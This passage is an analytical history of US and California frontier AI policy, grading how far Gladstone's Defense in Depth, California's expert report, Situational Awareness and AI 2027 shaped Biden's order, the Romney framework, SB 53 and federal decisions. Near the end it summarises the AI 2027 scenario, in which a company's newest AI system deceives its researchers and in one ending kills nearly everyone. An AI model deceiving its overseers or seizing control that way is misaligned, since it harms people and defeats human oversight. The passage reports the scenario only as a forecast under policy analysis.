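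The reporting rules most resemble the voluntary commitments. In July the companies had promised to test their models and protect the weights, and in October Biden made developers report on their tests and their protection of the weights. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the order required developers to report test results on four subjects: lower barriers to making biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The July commitments had listed very similar dangers in the same sequence, starting with how AI might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons.

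The two texts list the same four items in the same order, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared power of ten. This is the strongest textual match in the case, and the earlier text was the White House's own. Officials seem to have taken promises they had already negotiated and made them checkable. That explains the contents of the developers' reports without any involvement by Alstott, but it doesn't explain the thresholds or the rule about clusters.

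Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave another explanation. He told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening scenes, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and its crew. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about with AI. He said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and learned how easily software could clone a voice.

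Reed was in a position to know, and his story is the only testimony here about what influenced Biden personally. But he told it at least partly as a joke, to reporters covering the launch of a policy, and he did not say that the film had changed any decision. The film came out in July 2023, two months after Biden met the laboratory heads. It may have made him more willing to sign a strong order, but it did not supply the threshold for biological sequence data.

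### How strong is the case for each text?

The evidence that Alstott's testimony produced the reporting rules is weak. The testimony came before the order and shares a figure and several subjects with it, but RAND's reported private drafts could also explain those similarities, and work on the order had begun before he testified.

There is moderate evidence that the July paper on frontier AI regulation supplied the 10^26 figure, directly or through people who had read it. The paper suggested that figure for nearly the same purpose less than four months before the order. The main reason for doubt is that the figure was a natural choice. Without the paper, the order would probably still have had a compute threshold, and quite possibly the same one.

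There is better evidence for the influence of RAND's private drafts than for that of published texts. Politico's report and RAND's own statement make it moderately likely that RAND staff influenced section 4, although the best description of the drafts is a hostile senator's summary. Alstott's testimony was public from the day he gave it, but nobody outside the government could read the drafts or object to them while the order was being written.

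### Revocation

Biden's order was the first government action anywhere to put a compute threshold into effect, and critics soon attacked the threshold. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take 10^26 operations. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defended it as the best measure available. Under the order, the threshold was temporary and Commerce was required to update it.

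In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers, and in September it proposed another that would have required developers to report regularly. Both were still proposals when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. He then told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

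The 10^26 figure outlasted the order. California used it to define frontier models in a law signed in September 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to assess how advanced models could help with cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

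## Did the 2024 Gladstone report commissioned by the State Department change US policy?

The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* and paid $250,000 for it, so the report was more certain to reach officials than Alstott's testimony was. There is no record of whether anyone drafting Biden's 2023 executive order read that testimony. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI, delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

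The Gladstone report recommended that Congress outlaw the training of AI models above a certain size. It warned that, in the worst case, AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Headlines correctly described the report as government-commissioned, but its first page carries a disclaimer that the views in it "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State".

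### How the commission came about

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two brothers who ran an AI start-up, became seriously worried when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They left their start-up and spent the next year studying the risks and briefing security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to VentureBeat. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reported that many officials agreed the risks were significant but thought another department should deal with them.

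In late 2021 the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract.

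Gladstone therefore seems to have helped create the demand for its own report. The evidence for this is moderate, since the story comes from the company, which sells briefings and looks good in it. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris gave the officials more credit, saying Gladstone "happened upon" a team that recognised how important larger models would be. Either way, the officials were persuaded in conversation more than a year before the report existed.

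*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people. These included officials from three governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading laboratories. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers. The team also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government looked for flaws in the recommendations.

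The consultation was wide, but it was not a survey, because the authors chose whom to approach and already knew many of them. Egan reports in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* that they asked experts at the laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The authors acknowledged that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No obvious incident of that kind occurred in 2024, but this is a weak test of the estimates, because even the highest implied an 80% chance that there would be none.

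### The plan

Harris and colleagues worried that people might use advanced AI as a weapon, or that its developers might lose control of it. Their plan starts with steps the president could take within one to three years. An AI Observatory would track the technology, a task force would oversee interim safety rules for developers, and the government would tighten its controls on the supply of advanced chips. Meanwhile, the government would train officials, agree on warning signs, prepare for emergencies and pay for safety research.

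Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and issue licences. New laws would set out who was liable for harm and allow the government to act quickly in an emergency. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty, an international agency to check that countries obeyed it, and an agreement with allies to control the supply of chips.

The Gladstone report explained its limits on computing power in terms of "breakout" time, which is how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the best existing one. Its worked example used GPT-4 and aimed for a breakout time of 18 months under worst-case assumptions. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so a group would need to sustain about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Around 1,000 of the leading chips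 of 2023 could do that at a little over 40% of their top speed. A regulator that wanted 18 months' warning would have to detect anyone who assembled more chips than that, and the number would fall as algorithms improved.

The example sorted models into four tiers:

| Operations used in training | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | Few controls |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Developers check the model's abilities. A score of 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moves it up a tier |
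| 10^24 to 10^25 | Developers need a licence and must keep the weights secure |
| Above 10^25 | Training is illegal until there is better evidence of safety |

Under these figures, GPT-4, already a year old, would have exceeded the limit for training. TIME described the example as a higher limit, just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Harris and colleagues offered the numbers only as illustrations and expected regulators to set their own, but readers understandably treated them as proposals.

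The plan also recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The regulator might also block research that made algorithms more efficient, to keep the thresholds effective. The plan conceded that this could hurt American industry and might be unworkable.

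### Reception

TIME was the first to cover the report, on the day it was published, and CNN followed. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs. Existing policy used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report, and he did not expect it to change without an outside shock. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" as well as real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

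Writers on AI safety tended to like the plan's structure more than its numbers. Some argued that a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would outlaw models already on sale, and that 10^27 was the lowest ceiling that might be politically possible. Others replied that governments rarely lower limits, so a threshold has to look too strict at first to stay effective as algorithms improve. But a strict threshold would also give researchers a strong reason to improve algorithms faster.

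Even sympathetic readers doubted that the report would change anyone's mind. A few frightening remarks from laboratory staff are weak evidence of what the rest of the 200 people interviewed thought. The report would have been more persuasive if it had included a count of how many interviewees considered their own laboratory unprepared.

The proposal on weights was bound to offend open-source developers. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives to restricting it. Allen asked whether a ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe. That June, IBM vice president Chris Padilla made the wider case against licensing in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He argued that a large community inspecting a model would find more dangers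 than one company would, and that courts should hold developers and users liable for harm. His point about inspection is a good one for accidental flaws but weaker for deliberate misuse, because copies of a published model can't be recalled once someone finds a danger in it.

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson, asked about the report, praised Biden's executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

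### Romney's framework and bill

The Senate is the most promising place to look for the report's influence. In a letter dated 16 April, five weeks after the report's publication, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework for federal oversight of the most advanced models (U.S. Senate, 2024). In December they turned the framework into a bill, with Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor.

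| | Gladstone's plan | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons and loss of control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | The same, plus radiological threats |
| Threshold | Examples from 10^23 to 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Release | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | The government may review a model and block it |
| Largest training runs | Illegal | Allowed | Allowed |
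| Open weights | Possible ban | Licences for low-risk models | Same review as any other release |
| Regulator | New agency | New or existing body | New office in the Commerce Department |

The plan and the framework overlap mainly on licensing, which was not a new idea. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences in July 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system later that year.

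The letter's 28 footnotes are a better test, and none of them cites Gladstone. The letter lists the State Department among the bodies that had warned about AI, but the footnote cites a November 2023 report by the department's International Security Advisory Board, not *Defense in Depth*. The senators' staff did not limit themselves to official documents, since they also cited a speech on YouTube and an article about dirty bombs. They might still have left out Gladstone on purpose, to avoid being associated with a plan to ban large training runs.

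The footnotes also help date the work, because staff noted when they had last visited many of the web pages. Most of the dates are in February 2024, and one is 18 December 2023. In a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney said the group had spent "the last several months" on the framework. The report therefore fails the hoop test for being the framework's origin. It could have affected a late draft, or the senators' staff could have heard the same ideas from Gladstone earlier, but no record shows either.

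The framework also omits one of the two central dangers in Gladstone's *Defense in Depth*, that people might be unable to control AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (May 2024) praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously but urged them to cover this danger as well as misuse. If the senators had been working from *Defense in Depth*, they would have had to drop this danger.

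The textual matches are with Biden's order instead. The senators named the order as the source of their 10^26 threshold. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, defines a covered data centre using the order's figures for computing capacity and connection speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also traces the compute thresholds in American bills to the order. The bill's findings cite one Senate hearing, the September 2023 session at which Alstott testified, and do not mention Gladstone.

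Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have had 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its release if it posed poorly controlled risks to national security. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed. Senator Maggie Hassan's office attributed the bill to the senators' own framework in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

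Romney told Roll Call in June that a law was unlikely that year because "we move as slow as molasses". Senate leaders showed even less interest. Their road map for AI legislation, published two months after the Gladstone report, mentioned the possibility of severe harm from AI only in passing, as a concern of some participants at one briefing. The claim that *Defense in Depth* changed the framework or the bill gets the grade "none shown".

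### The executive branch

Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect the reports covered by its proposed rule of September 2024 in October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its plan. The rule resembles one of Gladstone's interim safeguards, and Gladstone's report might have influenced some detail of it, but nothing on record suggests that it did. The grade is again "none shown".

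The report was meant to help the nonproliferation bureau decide whether to monitor AI, and this is the one decision for which it certainly reached the right office in time. TIME asked what the bureau had decided and got no answer, and no programme or announcement since then has been tied to the report. The grade here is also "none shown", but for lack of records. The bureau may have acted on the report without saying so, and an internal memo could show whether it did.

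By 2025 federal policy had moved away from Gladstone's plan. Gladstone had wanted the government to consider making it a crime to publish model weights, but the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged developers to publish them because start-ups, government agencies and academic researchers could benefit. On exports, the Biden administration had moved in Gladstone's direction in January 2025 with a worldwide framework for access to advanced chips, but President Trump rescinded it and set out to promote American AI abroad (CNAS, 2025). The framework is not evidence of the report's influence, because Biden's officials had been restricting chip exports since 2022.

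Some of Trump's later decisions look more like Gladstone's plan. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported that by August the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Allen had said that only a shock would make the government go beyond reporting rules, and the arrival of models that could break into critical infrastructure may have been that shock. It explains the change of policy far better than a report from two years earlier. *Defense in Depth* also contains so many recommendations that some were likely to resemble later policy by chance.

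### What a commission proves

When a government commissions a report, someone in that government will receive it, which removes one of the usual doubts about a text's influence. But it is also harder to credit the report with later policy changes, because the officials who asked for it were already concerned and might have acted anyway.

Commissioning a report does not oblige anyone to accept its recommendations. The nonproliferation bureau had asked a fairly narrow question about its own responsibilities, but the report proposed new criminal offences, a licensing agency and a treaty. Only Congress or the president could put most of these in place, so the bureau could not have carried out much of the plan even if it had agreed with all of it. There is no sign that officials commissioned the report to put off a decision or to support one they had already made.

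The State Department's commissioning of the report probably did more for its publicity than for its chances of adoption. Other writers had already called for licences and limits on compute, but the department's name helped get these ideas covered on CNN. If the coverage changed how some officials thought about AI, that would be conceptual use, which seldom leaves a record.

### The authors' later work

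Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out, and that same day he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Congress passed nothing like the report's plan that year. The Harris brothers told VentureBeat that they would now focus on briefing Congress and the executive branch. Those briefings may have had more effect than the report, as the earlier ones apparently did, but no public account describes a decision that resulted from them.

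In April 2025 the brothers published a second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It examines what the government would need to do to run or protect a national effort to build AI far beyond human ability. It covers data centre security, spies among laboratory staff, control of the AI, and who would own and command the project. The public version has passages blacked out, with the length of each gap randomised so that readers cannot guess the missing words.

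Citing the report's authors, Perrigo wrote in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the preceding weeks. Even if they were right, officials pass around many documents they never act on, and no decision has been traced to this one. The second report is also graded "none shown".

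## Did California's expert report on frontier AI shape its 2025 law?

Unlike the State Department bureau that commissioned the Gladstone report, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had AI bills before him and the power to sign or veto them. On 29 September 2024 he vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed another bill by the same senator.

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (the figure in Biden's order) and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also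 have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Silicon Valley lobbied hard against SB 1047, and the bill also alarmed senior California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do.

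Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the working group. It published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

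### How SB 53 grew

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025* (2025), which summarises a copy from 5 March, lists only two main parts, which would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and begin planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The bill was much the same in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed it. The working group's report therefore fails the hoop test as the origin of the bill and of its whistleblower protections, because both existed before the draft report came out.

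Three weeks after the final report, Wiener greatly expanded the bill. The new text required large developers to publish their safety protocols and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The Assembly committee added more requirements that month, including yearly independent audits starting in 2030. In early September, after talks with the governor's office and companies, Wiener removed the audits and narrowed several other provisions. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8.

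| Subject | SB 1047 | The report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers adopt protocols before training and release redacted copies | Developers publish more about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
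| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations | Legislators consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Protection for employees who handle critical safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| Incidents | Developers report to the state | Developers must report and users may; the definition starts narrow | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may also report |
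| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Legislators avoid relying on computation alone, or on ordinary measures of company size | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

SB 1047 already covered almost every subject in the report, so the overlap in the table is weak evidence that SB 53 borrowed from the report. The wording of the July amendments is much better evidence.

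### Two matches in the July text

The report discusses three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether a rule will apply, how complex the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The July version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general redefine which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis shows that the bill told the attorney general to consider whether developers could know before training that the rules would apply, the "complexity" of working this out, and its "external verifiability". These are the report's three considerations in the same order, with some of the same words.

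The other match concerns pre-release testing. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers were given, whether they were independent, and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose. The July text required developers to publish all of this.

Both lists are too specific to be a coincidence, and neither appears in the descriptions of SB 1047 or the spring versions of SB 53. Whoever drafted the July amendments very probably worked from the report or its March draft.

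Wiener also told committee members on 11 September that after the working group reported, "We then incorporated aspects of that working report into SB 53", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The law's findings, in the California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models*, state that the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The committee's September analysis quotes long passages of the report beside the provisions they support. It opens by stating that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations, but later describes the bill more accurately as incorporating some of them.

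The evidence that the report changed the text of SB 53 is strong, because the matching lists don't depend on Wiener's word. He had a reason to exaggerate how much he relied on experts whom the governor had chosen.

The evidence is weak for the larger claim that California would have had no such disclosure rules without the report. The September analysis also lists SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as inspirations, and SB 53's definition of a foundation model closely follows the one the European Parliament adopted in 2023. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the bill "codifies" safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law mainly as a codification of those commitments. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks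 and incident reports.

The report also drew on the same network of people as earlier texts. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yoshua Bengio both reviewed the draft. Many of the report's ideas could have reached Wiener through other people.

### What the report could not protect

In July, the committee added audits expressly to carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment. Wiener removed them in September, and the committee's analyst noted that they had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. A summary of the extent of outside testers' involvement replaced the detailed disclosures about them. The attorney general lost the power to redefine who must comply, and the Department of Technology will instead advise the Legislature each year. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

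Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation of the late changes, says the panel recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. That overstates the panel's report, which said that wider coverage might improve accountability but would also cost more, and left the choice to legislators. The investigation's account of how much the law narrowed is better supported. Earlier drafts covered any employee, while the final law covers only those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks.

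One co-sponsor, Encode, said at the September hearing that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. One change did, by giving smaller developers of very large models some basic disclosure duties. But Encode's claim is hard to reconcile with the removal of the audits.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, also cited the report. They argued that the bill's revenue test ignored the report's warning against thresholds based on the size of the developer, since a small company such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The report did not settle the dispute, because it also said that an exemption based on revenue could make sense if legislators wanted to shield start-ups, which was Wiener's stated reason for the test.

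### Cover for the governor

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 was separate from Wiener's drafting of it. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the report "a roadmap" and wrote that "SB 53 builds on the work of this report". He had commissioned the report, so praising it also made his earlier veto look like the start of a careful process.

SB 53 did little to meet the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still applies mainly to the largest models, uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and does not vary its duties according to where people use a system. If Newsom had needed the experts' evidence before signing a bill, he should have wanted one with a different scope. The new law instead changed the burden on companies. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans and follow them.

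That lighter approach fits the report's emphasis on transparency, and Anthropic praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. But the veto had already shown Wiener, without the report, that Newsom would reject strict mandates.

The report was probably more useful as political cover. Wiener could present his amendments as the advice of the governor's own experts, which would have made a second veto awkward for Newsom to explain. The report also gave Newsom a way to sign another Wiener bill without appearing to give in. Encode AI (2025), which supported the bill, announced on 9 July that the amendments "would codify recommendations" from the working group.

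This use of research was political, but it could still have changed the outcome. Wiener's timing suggests he thought so. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), his spring bill disappointed safety advocates because it lacked SB 1047's reporting and auditing rules, and the final report "perhaps gave the green light" to add more. If so, waiting for the report also delayed the new provisions by several months.

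There is moderate evidence that the report helped persuade Newsom to sign SB 53. He cited it, but he had an interest in doing so, and he might have signed a bill this mild anyway. A memo from his staff comparing the bill with the report's advice, or a record of what they demanded in the September talks, could resolve much of the doubt.

### Why this case left better records

The report had a named client who would later sign or veto the bill. Wiener was publicly responsible for the bill's text, and the Legislature published dated versions of it, so anyone can see what was added before and after the report. Committee analysts explained the changes and cited the report by page. None of this was true of the Gladstone report, whose client has never said what it decided.

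The records are much less complete on what was removed from the bill. The Legislature does not publish who requests an amendment. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late changes, he said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told the newspaper that AI companies had warned that whistleblowers could do harm by revealing trade secrets. The experts' influence is therefore easier to see in public records than the companies', although the companies may have had more say over the final text.

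### The law after 2025

It is too early to judge from public records how well SB 53 works. The first anonymised summary of incidents from the state's Office of Emergency Services is not due until January 2027, and neither is the attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Companies' frameworks are public, but many developers had such documents before the law required them.

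In late 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole of the state's RAISE Act with language taken "nearly verbatim" from California's SB 53, according to City & State New York reporting cited by the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI and a political fund backed by technology investors had lobbied her to align the stricter New York bill with California's law. The bill's sponsors resisted, and the version she signed that December kept stronger rules on accountability and liability.

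Newsom hoped the law would push the federal government to set national standards. On 11 December 2025, President Trump instead ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

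## Did Situational Awareness and AI 2027 change policy in Washington?

Federal officials and people close to them read *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), but it is much harder to find a decision that either one changed. Both are long forecasts that former OpenAI employees put online, and both described AI overtaking human researchers within a few years while the United States raced China to control it. The federal government has published no record of its response comparable to California's dated drafts of SB 53.

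### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent about a year on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the real reason was a memo he had written criticising the company's security, but OpenAI denied this. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays.

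In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models grew by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better algorithms added the same amount. Together they multiply "effective compute" by ten every year. At that rate, it would grow about 60,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027, close to the five orders of magnitude he expected. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a model can use its intelligence, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that works through long tasks.

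He then used an analogy to estimate how much more capable this growth would make AI. He put OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) at that of a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work of a human expert, and called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The analogy is the weakest step in the argument, because a trend in computing power can continue without producing the same gain in ability each time.

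Aschenbrenner expected that once AGI existed, hundreds of millions of copies would take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, which would give a decisive military advantage to whichever country had it first. The computing clusters needed might cost a trillion dollars each and require the United States to increase its electricity output by tens of percent. He also thought the laboratories' security was so poor that they were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

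Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would have to step in, and he predicted some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the United States to lead a coalition of democracies. He did not think this required nationalisation, and suggested that the laboratories might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

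Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, and called a government project inevitable. If he was right, his essays could only speed up the project, not originate it. He did want it to start sooner, because he thought officials would need a couple of years to prepare. His account of the atomic bomb also gives less credit to Einstein's letter than to the experiments that convinced most scientists a bomb was possible.

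### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, led the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It tells the month-by-month story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. China steals one of the company's models, and fear of losing the lead makes it harder for the Americans to slow down. Then researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. In one ending, the company carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a system it can control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

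AI 2027 did not propose a programme for officials to adopt, so later decisions are unlikely to repeat its wording. Evidence of its influence would have to come from what decision-makers said about it.

### Who read them

*Situational Awareness* spread quickly. An October 2025 Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around and that he was holding private discussions with policymakers, but it does not name any of them. It mentions one public endorsement, from Ivanka Trump, who praised the essays on social media. She was a White House adviser in her father's first term but held no office in his second.

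Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that he could imagine "some general or national security person" reading Situational Awareness and deciding that it required action. Aaronson was speculating about a hypothetical reader, but people have repeated similar thoughts often enough that they can sound like reports of actual events.

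There is better evidence that a senior official read *AI 2027*. In an interview published in May 2025, within two months of the text's publication, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. There is such direct evidence for very few other texts about AI.

Vance had read *AI 2027* when Douthat interviewed him, but he did not name any decision it had changed. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The danger of a race is central to *AI 2027*, but American politicians had given the same reason for rejecting a pause two years earlier, when the Senate discussed FLI's letter. Two months after the interview, the White House published an AI Action Plan that aimed to speed up AI development. The claim that *AI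 2027* changed a federal decision is graded "none shown".

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The strongest candidate for a decision influenced by *Situational Awareness* is a November 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. The panel put it at the top of its annual report. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating, DX, so that suppliers filled those orders first.

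The commission's report clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's essays. He predicted in June that officials would soon be asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", and, like the commission, he expected the government to work through contracts. The report came out five months later, so the essays were early enough to have influenced it, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

Harris and Harris, the brothers behind the Gladstone reports, wrote in 2025 that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essays. This supports the claim that he popularised the idea but weakens the claim that he originated it. The brothers probably began their own study of such a project before his essays came out, since it took 12 months and was published in April 2025.

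The commission's version also lacks most of what was distinctive in Aschenbrenner's. Its recommendation omits merging the laboratories, moving researchers to a secure site and forming a coalition of democracies. The DX rating does not come from his chapter on the project. Both texts draw a comparison with the atomic bomb, but that is the first example many Americans think of when they want the government to do something large and technical quickly. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, had compared AI weapons to the bomb in The New York Times in July 2023, and one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to Karp.

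The recommendation appears to have come from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken. In an interview with Axios (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues, "when I put this idea on the table", that China might surprise the United States at any time and that Americans should not wait for their intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published excerpt, but Axios had condensed the conversation and did not ask what he had been reading, so this is only weak evidence against the essays' influence.

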